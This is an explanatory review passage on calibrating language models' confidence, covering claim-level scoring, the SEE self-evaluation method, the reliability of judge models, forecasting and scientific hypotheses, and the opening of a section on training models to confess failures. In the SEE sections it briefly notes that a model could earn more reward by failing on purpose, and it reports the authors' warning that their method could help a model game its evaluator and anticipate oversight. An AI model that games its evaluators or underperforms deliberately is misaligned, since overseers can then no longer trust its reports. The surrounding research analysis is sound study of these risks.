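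The models were trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten question sets, including maths. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score here compares accuracy with the model's consistency, not with its stated confidence.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, no self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
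| Llama, with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen, no self-assessment | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen, with self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, special prompt | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, special prompt | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Self-assessment made the biggest difference to transfer. Without it, Qwen's faithfulness rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA but fell on six of the other nine datasets. With it, Qwen and Llama both scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on every dataset. These small models were more faithful than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but were right much less often, so a user cannot judge how far to trust an answer from faithfulness alone. For Llama, self-assessment improved faithfulness but made consistency a worse guide to correctness.

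Another model then rewrites each answer, replacing the scores with ordinary hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not certain, but". Liu and colleagues kept this step separate from training so that a developer can change the style for a different audience without retraining. They also note that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few stock phrases. Faithfulness after rewriting was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, almost the same as before. Human judges preferred these hedges to those of an earlier method at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context.

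Measuring faithfulness doesn't require an answer key, which is an advantage for open-ended work, but the training still used one for its correctness reward. Consistency is also harder to interpret in free writing, because a model asked ten times for an opening to a wedding speech may write ten different ones without being uncertain about anything.

### What checking claims leaves out

*LoVeC* focuses on factuality partly because people can assess it more objectively than creativity or coherence, and leaves creative writing to future work. Band and colleagues removed subjective claims from the biographies before checking the rest. Both choices make sense for measuring calibration, but they leave out much of what makes writing good or bad.

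One gap is that scoring claims for accuracy doesn't measure how well a model selects facts. Vague claims are safer than precise ones, and Band and colleagues think this is why their model's biographies were more accurate than those of the model trained for correctness. "He worked in motor racing" counts as much as the name of the team. Liu and Wang had to check that claims were relevant, because a model could otherwise earn rewards for true statements that don't address the question. They also subtracted 0.6 points per claim, so a true claim earns 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6. A claim is therefore worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This limits padding but ignores how important the claim is. They measured omissions separately, against lists of facts that an answer should contain, and someone has to write such a list for every question.

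Emphasis is even harder to check. A surgeon's biography could spend four sentences on a complaint that the hospital dismissed and one on thirty years of successful operations. Even if every sentence is true and so deserves a confidence of 10, the reader gets the wrong impression of the surgeon.

Arguments depend on how sentences fit together. Two sentences in the *Daubert* answer contradict each other, and scoring each one separately can at best flag the false one. In a policy report, a checker could confirm that a mayor took office in May and that crime fell that year, but not that the mayor's reforms caused the fall. If the checker marks that conclusion as unverifiable and drops it, the calibration score covers the background facts but not the report's main conclusion.

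Usefulness depends on who is reading and why. Band and colleagues come closest to testing this with their simulated reader, because a paragraph that leaves out the answer gets a poor reward. But they derived each writing task from the question the reader would later answer, so the task indicated which fact mattered. Someone who asks for a biography before a job interview may not know which facts they need until the interview starts. Combining sentence scores cannot show whether the biography prepared them well, because that is a judgment about the whole text.

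## Predicting a judge's score on open-ended answers

A judge model can assess a whole text, unlike a set of sentence scores. Researchers already use such assessments in place of an answer key, so a model could learn to predict how a judge will rate its own answer. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to do this. They call the method Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE) because the models could already predict the judge's ratings to some extent before training.

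### Five scores instead of a probability

The main experiments use Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that has not been trained to follow instructions. The model answers an open-ended request and then adds five whole-number scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The judge, GPT-5.4, rates the answer on the same attributes without seeing the model's scores. The attributes come from HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers rated by people.

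In one test request, a user asked how to stop the Anki browser, part of a flashcard program, from shutting down when opened. The untrained model suggested clearing cookies and disabling browser extensions, which makes little sense for a desktop program. It rated its answer 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, while GPT-5.4 rated it 2 for both. After training, the model wrote a better but still mediocre answer and rated it 5 for both. GPT-5.4 rated that answer 5 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness.

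A predicted score of 8 for correctness is an estimate that the judge will give an 8, with no probability attached. Zhang and colleagues call the match between predicted and actual scores "calibration", but "agreement" is a better name because a close match shows only that the predictions are accurate.

### The reward

SEE alternates between two training phases. The first is reinforcement learning with the reward

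0.7 × quality + 0.3 × agreement.

Quality is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. It leaves out complexity and verbosity, because a longer or more intricate answer is not always better. Agreement covers all five attributes. If d is the average absolute difference between the model's scores and the judge's, then

agreement = (1 − d/9)².

A response without five readable scores gets −1, however good the answer is.

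For the Anki request, the untrained model's scores were 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, and the judge's were 2, 2, 8, 2 and 4. The average difference is 2.8, so agreement is 0.47. Quality is 0.44, and the reward would be 0.45. The trained model's scores were off by 0.8 on average, so agreement is 0.83. Its quality is 0.63, and its reward is 0.69.

In rare cases, a model can still earn more under this reward by failing on purpose. A worthless answer that gets five zeros, all correctly predicted, earns 0.3. An honest attempt with an agreement of 0.5 earns more than that if the judge's scores for the three quality attributes average above about 2 out of 9. The model averaged about 5 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, so failing on purpose would earn more only on requests it handles very badly.

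Squaring the agreement discourages the model from always predicting middling scores because it penalizes large errors less per point than small ones. Zhang and colleagues also say it discourages such predictions, but they claim that it puts more pressure on large errors. The first point of error lowers the squared agreement by 0.21 and the sixth by only 0.09. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give an answer 2 or 8 on every attribute. Predicting 5 throughout earns 0.44, while predicting 8 throughout earns 0.56 on average, so the model does better by predicting one of the two scores than their average. Under a squared-error penalty, like that of the Brier score, the average would be the best prediction.

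### Why the second phase trains only the scores

In the second phase, the researchers take answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, replace its scores with the judge's, and fine-tune the model on the result. They compute the training loss only on the tokens of the five scores.

Zhang and colleagues use the second phase partly for speed. The judge's scores show which of the model's five scores was wrong, while a single reward doesn't. They leave the answer out of the loss because the model would otherwise learn to imitate the answers it is trained on. Many of these are bad, because they sample evenly from low, middling and high scores so that the model learns to predict all of them. When they trained on the whole response instead, quality on WildBench fell from 0.567 to 0.499.

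Training only on the score tokens can still make the answers worse, because the same parameters produce both. When Zhang and colleagues ran the second phase without reinforcement learning, quality on WildBench fell from 0.560 before training to 0.464. It also fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on two other sets, though hardly at all on HelpSteer2. Some of the drop may come from counting only responses with readable scores, since the figures before and after training may then cover different requests.

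The second phase alone gave an agreement of 0.601 on WildBench, compared with 0.609 for the full method. Ordinary supervised training on the judge's scores produced nearly all the improvement in prediction on WildBench and about two thirds of the improvement on HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that SEE needs only 160 training requests, about 31 times fewer than the method they compare it with. But the model answers each request eight times in each of 15 cycles, so the judge scores up to 19,200 answers. The same calculation gives about 80,000 for the other method, so SEE uses about four times fewer judge calls.

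### Results on open-ended requests

The comparison method, adapted RLCR, runs only the first phase, on about 5,000 requests. It uses SEE's reward, so unlike the original RLCR, it does not train the model to state a probability of being right.

The table shows agreement with GPT-5.4 on new HelpSteer2 requests and three other sets of open-ended requests. The brackets show the minimum average error in points, calculated by reversing the formula. For example, an agreement of 0.609 gives 9 × (1 − √0.609) ≈ 2.0. The errors are minimums because the published figures average the squared agreement over many answers.

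| Test set | Before training | Adapted RLCR | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 (1.8) | 0.675 (1.6) | 0.731 (1.3) |
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 (1.5) | 0.716 (1.4) | 0.746 (1.2) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 (2.5) | 0.547 (2.3) | 0.609 (2.0) |
| WildBench | 0.504 (2.6) | 0.541 (2.4) | 0.609 (2.0) |

SEE gave the best predictions on all four sets. On WildBench, it reduced the average error from about 2.6 points to about 2, and with Llama-3-8B-Base from 3.5 to 2.4. The quality of Qwen's answers on WildBench hardly changed, rising from 0.560 to 0.567, or less than a tenth of a point out of 9. Yet when GPT-5.4 compared the answers directly, the trained model scored 58% against the untrained one, counting ties as half a win.

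### The missing baseline

An error of 2 points is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple predictor would do. Zhang and colleagues compare the model with random guessing but not with always predicting the judge's average score. On WildBench, that average was about 5 for the three quality attributes. If the judge's scores typically fall about 2 points from 5, always predicting 5 would do as well as the trained model. The published results do not include the spread of the judge's scores, so readers can't make this comparison.

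Random guessing is a weak baseline. A model that picked digits at random would be off by 2.5 points on average when the judge gives 4 or 5, and by 3.7 when the judge gives 1 or 8. The untrained model's error of 2.6 on WildBench may therefore not be much better than guessing.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found this problem in tests of how well models predict their own behaviour. One task asks a model whether a change to a prompt would change its answer. If the answer changes only 5% of the time, always saying "no" scores 95%. They therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall distribution, for example by always predicting the average or the most common answer. A model that does no better than the dummy has a skill of zero, whatever its raw score.

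Two other results suggest that SEE learned more than to predict the average score. First, its agreement with the judge stays fairly steady across the range of judge scores, whereas the untrained model's drops at the extremes, as a constant prediction's would. Second, the judge's score was among the trained model's five most probable digits 74% of the time on WildBench, up from 67% before training. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues compare it with the 50% expected from random choice. Always listing the five digits the judge gives most often would also beat 50%, unless the judge used all ten equally often.

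The five attributes also overlap. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between its human ratings of correctness and helpfulness, so predicting both is not much harder than predicting one. Complexity and verbosity are nearly unrelated to helpfulness, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.06. A model can probably predict them from an answer's length and style without assessing whether the answer is correct, yet they make up two fifths of the agreement score. However, Zhang and colleagues report better predictions on every attribute for WildBench and Arena-Hard.

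### The same answers under other judges

To check whether the model had only learned GPT-5.4's scoring habits, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the same answers. SEE's predictions agreed best with both judges' scores on every test set, followed by those of adapted RLCR and then the untrained model. On WildBench, SEE reduced the average error in predicting Claude's scores from 3.1 to 2.2 points, and Gemini's from 2.5 to 1.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned a notion of quality that transfers between judges.

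The judges differed in strictness. Claude gave the trained model's WildBench answers an average quality score of 4.4, GPT-5.4 gave them 5.1 and Gemini gave them 5.8. The 1.4-point gap between Claude and Gemini is more than twice the 0.6-point reduction in error that SEE achieved with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

Three judges are also weaker evidence than they seem if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With n judges and a correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

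n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including ones from different providers, so the figure for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini may be below 2.1.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their evaluators are language models, so the results measure transfer between judges, not agreement with people. They also trained each condition only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. The gains in agreement appeared on all four sets and with both models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the tiny gains in quality could be.

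### An alternative to transfer

SEE trains directly on open-ended requests, so these results do not show that calibration learned on maths carries over to open-ended work. The model does have to generalize from HelpSteer2 requests to those in WildBench, but the judge, the five attributes and the answer format stay the same. Zhang and colleagues did not test transfer from maths, which would require training a model's confidence on maths, then checking whether the model predicts a judge's scores on WildBench better than it did before training.

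SEE also trains the model to predict a judge's scores, which can differ from the answer's actual quality. For example, a model asked for a short talk about the Great Wall of China might write that astronauts can see the wall from the Moon. If the judge also treats this claim as true, it may give the talk a 9 for correctness. A model that predicted a 9 would match the judge's correctness score exactly, even though the talk contains a false claim.

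Judges may share more errors with a small model than with a stronger one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked other models' answers against their own. They systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when those answers matched their own. The questions had an answer key, but the same bias may apply when GPT-5.4 scores a 4-billion-parameter model's open-ended answers, since that model is also much weaker than its judge.

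Reinforcement learning against a judge can also teach a model to please that judge. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to help a model anticipate automated oversight and game its evaluator.

### How well judges' scores reflect quality

Judges agree with people much more on some criteria than on others. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge checked AI agents' work against a list of specific requirements and made the same decision as a human 96% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.90. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. *ELBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between a judge and human experts on open-ended educational tasks, close to the agreement among the experts themselves. That judge was the best of several candidates, and its final label was the majority vote of nine attempts.

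In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five judges and three human raters on the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Judge and judge | Human and human | Judge and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
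| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the two more subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% to 66% as high. On the checkable criterion, it was 88%. If the judges agreed because they were all recognizing quality, they should also agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the judges share a standard that differs from the human one, and that averaging more judges moves the result towards that shared standard. In a separate health benchmark, training judges on human ratings made them use more of the scale but hardly improved the direction of their scores. The gap between judges and people may be smaller in English, which makes up far more of the judges' training data.

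This suggests that the scores in SEE fall on the less reliable side, because its judge rates a whole answer on broad qualities such as helpfulness. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 directly in *JudgmentBench*. They had 51 lawyers assess legal work written by a language model at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers, and then GPT-5.4, either scored each piece against a detailed list of criteria or chose the better of two pieces. The average correlation between GPT-5.4's ranking of the three levels and the lawyers' was 0.20 with scores and 0.38 with comparisons. A model that predicted GPT-5.4's scores perfectly would agree with the lawyers just as weakly.

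The low correlation is only partly due to GPT-5.4. The lawyers' own scores had a correlation of just 0.15 with the intended order, against 0.91 when they compared pieces directly. People seem to find it easier to say which of two pieces is better than to score each one, and SEE relies on scores. But length can bias comparisons. The better pieces tended to be longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for them beyond chance.

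One possible remedy is to keep only criteria that judges apply consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with the legal data in *CalibratedRubric* and raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. They note that consistent judging is necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse the result. Filtering can also remove the criteria that matter most to a client, such as whether a legal argument is persuasive, if judges apply them inconsistently.

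Using more judges does not solve the problem either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) had 17 judges vote on which of two answers was better on items from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies. The majority vote was wrong on 34% of items, while random guessing would be wrong on 50%. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, a panel of five judges was wrong on 37%. Some of the Chatbot Arena errors are probably differences of taste, since people also disagree with each other. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* agreed with their colleagues' majority choice only 66% of the time.

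Adding a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested specialized decision models alongside language models and found that the two kinds made many of the same errors and agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

### How far to trust a judge's confidence

SEE treats every score from the judge as exact. Giving less weight to scores the judge was unsure about could improve it, but this requires the judge's confidence to be accurate. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right.

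*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut et al., 2026) tested the confidence of seven open models that marked students' science answers against specific requirements. The models' marks were right about 70% to 78% of the time, but 86% of their confidence estimates were above 0.8. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.17, and the best model's was 0.10. The average AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.57 and 0.64, so a teacher who rechecked only the low-confidence marks would miss many of the mistakes.

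Calibration also transfers poorly between tasks when the model acts as a judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct on eight kinds of task, including maths, code, factual questions and summaries. Eight small judges had an average Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23, only slightly better than that baseline.

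Afrin and Shihab then corrected the small judges' probabilities on one kind of task using marked answers from another. Platt scaling, a common correction method, made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. A simpler correction based on 16 marked answers from the new task made it worse in only 9%. Most of these tasks have an answer key, so 16 marked answers are easy to get. For essays or advice, a person would have to do the marking, and the lawyers' results suggest that one expert's 16 scores might not match another's.

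## Forecasts, research and advice: outcomes that arrive late or never

A judge model can grade an essay in seconds, but the grade may be wrong. A forecast can be checked more reliably against the eventual outcome, but that can take months to arrive. Later experiments can likewise confirm or refute some research claims. With advice to a particular person, we often never learn whether it was right.

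### Training a forecaster on past news

A language model's training text ends at some date, so researchers can train the model to forecast later events whose outcomes they already know, without waiting for new events to happen. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster this way in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*.

Chandak and colleagues began with about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One model wrote up to three questions about each article. Another discarded unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer, which left about 52,000 of the original 745,000. A typical question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Chandak and colleagues call such questions open-ended because the model answering them gets no list of options, but each has one right answer, usually the name of a person or place. They used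 few yes-or-no questions because a model with bad reasoning still gets about half of those right and is rewarded for them.

Qwen3-8B reads up to five news extracts from at least a month before the outcome, then gives its best guess and a probability. Chandak and colleagues first tried the RLCR reward, which is very small for honest answers to hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.0025 on average, while answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence scores 0. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a right answer raised the average reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525 and reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence. Accuracy rose more than under the RLCR reward, and the Brier score was equally good.

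The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, answered 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not in the training set. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, though several larger models got more answers right.

The researchers also found, in a smaller experiment, that forecasting skill carried over poorly between questions with free-text answers and yes-or-no questions. They scored forecasts with the RLCR formula, under which higher is better and always stating 0% earns 0. Training on free-text questions raised accuracy on such questions from 19.3% to 22.4% and the score from −0.009 to 0.086. A model that got 22.4% right and stated 22.4% every time would score only 0.050, so the trained model had learned to tell its better guesses from its worse ones. Training only on yes-or-no questions raised the free-text score to just 0.004.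 Training only on free-text questions did not improve results on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

### From forecasts to ordinary benchmarks

Chandak and colleagues then tested the forecaster on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro without giving it any news articles, and calibration improved on all three. They chart the gains but do not discuss their size. The 2026 conference version, *Curating the Future*, repeats the claim that calibration generalizes to unrelated benchmarks.

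This is transfer to a different kind of task, since none of the three benchmarks is about future events. But the transfer is from forecasts to short answers with a key, which are easier to check, while essays and advice are harder to check than forecasts. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts, such as a written analysis of how a conflict might develop, because it is unclear how to grade them.

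Part of the gain may come from practice at giving low confidences. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B rarely gave them on maths before any such training. The model gets most forecasting questions wrong, so it has many chances to learn that a low confidence can be right. Lower confidences would help on SimpleQA, where small models are usually wrong, even if the model became no better at identifying its mistakes. Measuring AUROC on the same three benchmarks would help to separate the effect of lower confidences from any improvement in identifying mistakes.

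Some forecasts take too long to check even with this method. For questions that resolve as late as 2028, Chandak and colleagues tested whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, the chances of an event happening and not happening should add up to 100%. Their summary reports a 44% improvement on one measure of inconsistency, but their detailed table gives 15%. Inconsistency rose by 46% on the check that compares an event with its opposite. Even a perfectly consistent forecaster can be wrong, so these checks cannot replace comparing forecasts with outcomes.

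### Follow-up work on forecasting

A forecasting model's calibration can get worse when its news source changes. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which also started from Qwen3-8B and was trained on Chandak and colleagues' questions. Its confidence averaged about 50%, but its accuracy was about 37%. Its forecasts were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%.

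| Test questions | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 |

The probe, which reads the model's internal representations, was better calibrated on all three sets. On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from about 0.76 to 0.59, so stated confidence was a weak guide to which forecasts to trust. The training used a variant of RLVR, so this result may not apply to OpenForecaster-8B, whose reward included a Brier term.

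Sarfati and colleagues also looked at where the confidence comes from. The 8B model got 86% to 94% of questions right when the news extracts mentioned the answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't. A larger version stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it reasoned first. Much of the confidence therefore seems to depend on what the model reads in the prompt. If so, a forecasting model may have learned partly to notice whether its sources contain a likely answer, which is less useful when it has no sources.

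Each event provides little feedback, since one outcome can't show whether 70% was a good estimate. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses each outcome to score forecasts that the model made on several earlier dates, each based on the evidence it had found by then. On two forecasting benchmarks, this did better than training on forecasts from a single date. *AlphaBet* also shows that dividing rewards by their spread, a common step in reinforcement learning, can push the model away from stating its true probability. Chandak and colleagues had left this step out for stability.

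*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody has tested Chandak and colleagues' model with real money or in tournaments against expert forecasters. Professional forecasters still beat individual bots in Metaculus's contests, according to *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*. Among the winning bots in autumn 2025, setting a maximum and minimum for stated probabilities was the practice most closely linked to a good result.

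### Hypotheses and experiments

A later result can also settle a scientific claim. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 96,000 biological hypotheses in three fields: the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. A hypothesis might be that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The result of a real experiment, which the model does not see, determines whether the hypothesis counts as true.

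Exactly half of the hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but gave probabilities that were too low. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with a Brier reward improved both calibration and ranking. A version that outputs a single number instead of text reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82.

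Igoe and colleagues trained this version on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained model's Brier performance when tested on drug effects but only 26% when tested on genetic variants. Its calibration carried over to the new field, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not.

Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the even split between true and false hypotheses may explain this, since a model could look calibrated in a new field just by keeping its confidence near 50%. In actual research, the share of hypotheses that turn out to be true varies between fields, and a model would have to estimate it.

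Calibrated probabilities can still be useful for planning. Igoe and colleagues calculated which experiment would reduce the trained model's uncertainty most. Choosing experiments this way gave about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as asking a frontier model to choose. When they asked the trained model itself to choose, it did no better than the other models.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts on 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts got about 20%. Models and experts also rated from 1 to 5 how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest, while the models' accuracy stayed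 at about 20% whatever rating they gave.

The ratings are not probabilities, so this tests ranking more than calibration. It also shows that some questions are more predictable than others. The models themselves did better on questions that the experts had rated as predictable, but could not identify which questions they would answer more reliably. Giving the models relevant background knowledge raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points and left their confidence roughly unchanged.

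Researchers have also trained models to judge research ideas before anyone runs an experiment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) measures confidence by the probabilities a model assigns to the words it generates. Confidence matched accuracy well for predictions that did not depend on the order in which the model saw the ideas. The paper suggests that its right-or-wrong training reward may have harmed calibration at low confidence.

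### Turning a research task into a score

A research task such as explaining how a new polymer conducts electricity has no single outcome to wait for. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses detailed rubrics to grade such tasks. Scientists wrote problems that would take a researcher at least three to five hours, each with a rubric worth 10 points. One chemistry rubric gives a full point for explaining why the traditional way of making a compound offers little control over certain positions in the molecule, and half a point for mentioning limitations without that explanation. GPT-5 marks each answer against the rubric, and 7 points or more counts as a success. The best models succeeded on 25% of these problems, while GPT-5.2 got 77% of the benchmark's olympiad-style problems right.

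The benchmark scores answers, not confidence, but a model could still predict whether it will pass by stating its chance of scoring at least 7. That chance would be very sensitive to small differences in quality. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items and the model has the same independent chance of earning each.

| Chance of earning each point | Average score | Chance of 7 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
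|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 38% | 17% |
| 70% | 7 | 65% | 38% |
| 80% | 8 | 88% | 68% |

A model that correctly states 65% confidence under a pass mark of 7 would be overconfident by 27 percentage points under a pass mark of 8. FrontierScience's guidelines describe 7 to 8 points as a successful solution, so either mark would be defensible. If the model instead stated the score it expected, no pass mark would be needed, and a squared penalty would still reward an honest estimate.

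The confidence would also be a prediction of GPT-5's marks. A rubric makes those marks more reliable than a general helpfulness rating, because judges agree with people more closely on specific requirements. But a rubric can reward only what its author thought of, so an answer that solves the problem in an unexpected way might lose points for omitting steps it did not need.

No published study appears to have trained a model's confidence on maths or factual questions and then tested it on tasks like these or on whole research reports. Igoe and colleagues came closest, but they tested transfer only from one field of biology to another, with the same question format and a definite outcome each time.

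### Medical, legal and financial questions

Most evidence about confidence in professional subjects comes from questions with an answer key. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked 12 models for answers and confidences on SimpleQA and on the medical exam questions of MedQA. The frontier and large models had an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero on MedQA, but all 12 models had an ECE between 0.49 and 0.84 on SimpleQA.

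The MedQA result does not show that the models could recognize their medical mistakes, because a model that gave every answer the same confidence would also have an ECE near zero if that confidence matched its overall accuracy. Harder questions can expose this problem, as they did for the model Wang, Ma and Liu trained on MedQA.

Wu and colleagues also propose a score that reflects the cost of acting on a wrong answer. It takes the scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer costs more the surer the user wants to be, and averages it over all confidence thresholds. An answer with stated confidence s then earns

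right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s).

At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.80 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 99%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 3.6, so one mistake outweighs three right answers. Penalizing confident mistakes this heavily is sensible when a doctor might act on the answer, but ECE does not give them this extra weight.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tests more than ten methods that estimate confidence from a model's internal representations. It uses about 347,000 answers from six reasoning models to legal, financial, clinical, mathematical and general questions. The best AUROC was 0.67 and the best ECE was 0.15, and no method was best on both. The researchers could mark the answers to all the questions right or wrong.

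A medical exam question gives the relevant facts about a patient and has one right option, but someone who asks a chatbot whether their chest pain can wait until Monday may leave out the most important fact. The outcome can also mislead. If there was a 5% chance of a heart attack and the person waited and was fine, telling them to wait was still bad advice. If they went to hospital and the doctors treated them, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

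No published study appears to have tested whether confidence trained on verifiable tasks carries over to advice whose results were followed up. In the closest experiment, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, training on trivia improved calibration on MedQA, but MedQA consists of medical exam questions. For financial decisions, the closest equivalent would be a test of forecasters with real money, which is also missing.

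### Splitting advice into forecasts and value judgements

Advice usually combines predictions with a judgement about what is worth having, so confidence in the advice as a whole does not refer to a definite event. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), on AI agents for science, likewise argues that confidence in a decision must refer to something clear, such as whether the chosen action is correct.

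Suppose the nurse who is thinking of becoming a teacher gets the advice "Yes, retrain, 80% confident". A more useful answer would separate the parts of that judgment.

| Part of the advice | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| She finishes the training course within two years | 85% | The college's records |
| If she finishes, she has a permanent teaching job within a year | 90% | Her contract |
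| The new career is worth the lost pay and the risk | None | Nothing outside her own priorities |

The two forecasts together give her a 76.5% chance of a permanent teaching job. Whether she should retrain depends on how she weighs success against failure. If she counts getting the job as a gain of 10 and failing as a loss of 20, retraining is worth 0.765 × 10 − 0.235 × 20 = 2.95, so she should do it. A colleague with the same chances and three children to support might count failing as a loss of 40. Retraining would then be worth 0.765 × 10 − 0.235 × 40 = −1.75, so staying is better. The right advice would differ for the two nurses even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated for both.

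Asking the nurse in five years whether she is glad she retrained would settle a forecast about her satisfaction, which a model could be trained to predict. It would not settle the value judgement, because she would be comparing teaching with a nursing career she did not have, and five years in a school may have changed what she cares about.

Even the forecasts within advice are hard to use for training when they resolve only if the person follows the advice. If a nurse is advised to move into teaching but stays in nursing, nobody finds out whether she would have got the teaching job. A forecast about interest rates, given to someone asking about a mortgage, resolves whether or not they take the advice.

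People who do follow the advice may not report back, either. Suppose 100 nurses retrain and 70 of them get a teaching job. If all 70 answer a follow-up survey but only 10 of the other 30 do, the recorded success rate is 70 out of 80, or 88%. A model trained to match those records would estimate the next nurse's chance at 88%, when the true figure was 70%.

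## Training models to report their own failures

After finishing a task, a model can also report whether it met each requirement, without giving a probability. A report such as "I did not keep to the word limit" is about finished work, so checking it doesn't require waiting months for an outcome. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to make such reports, which the company calls confessions. The training needs no answer key, so developers can use it on essays and advice as well as maths.

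### Rewarding the report for honesty alone

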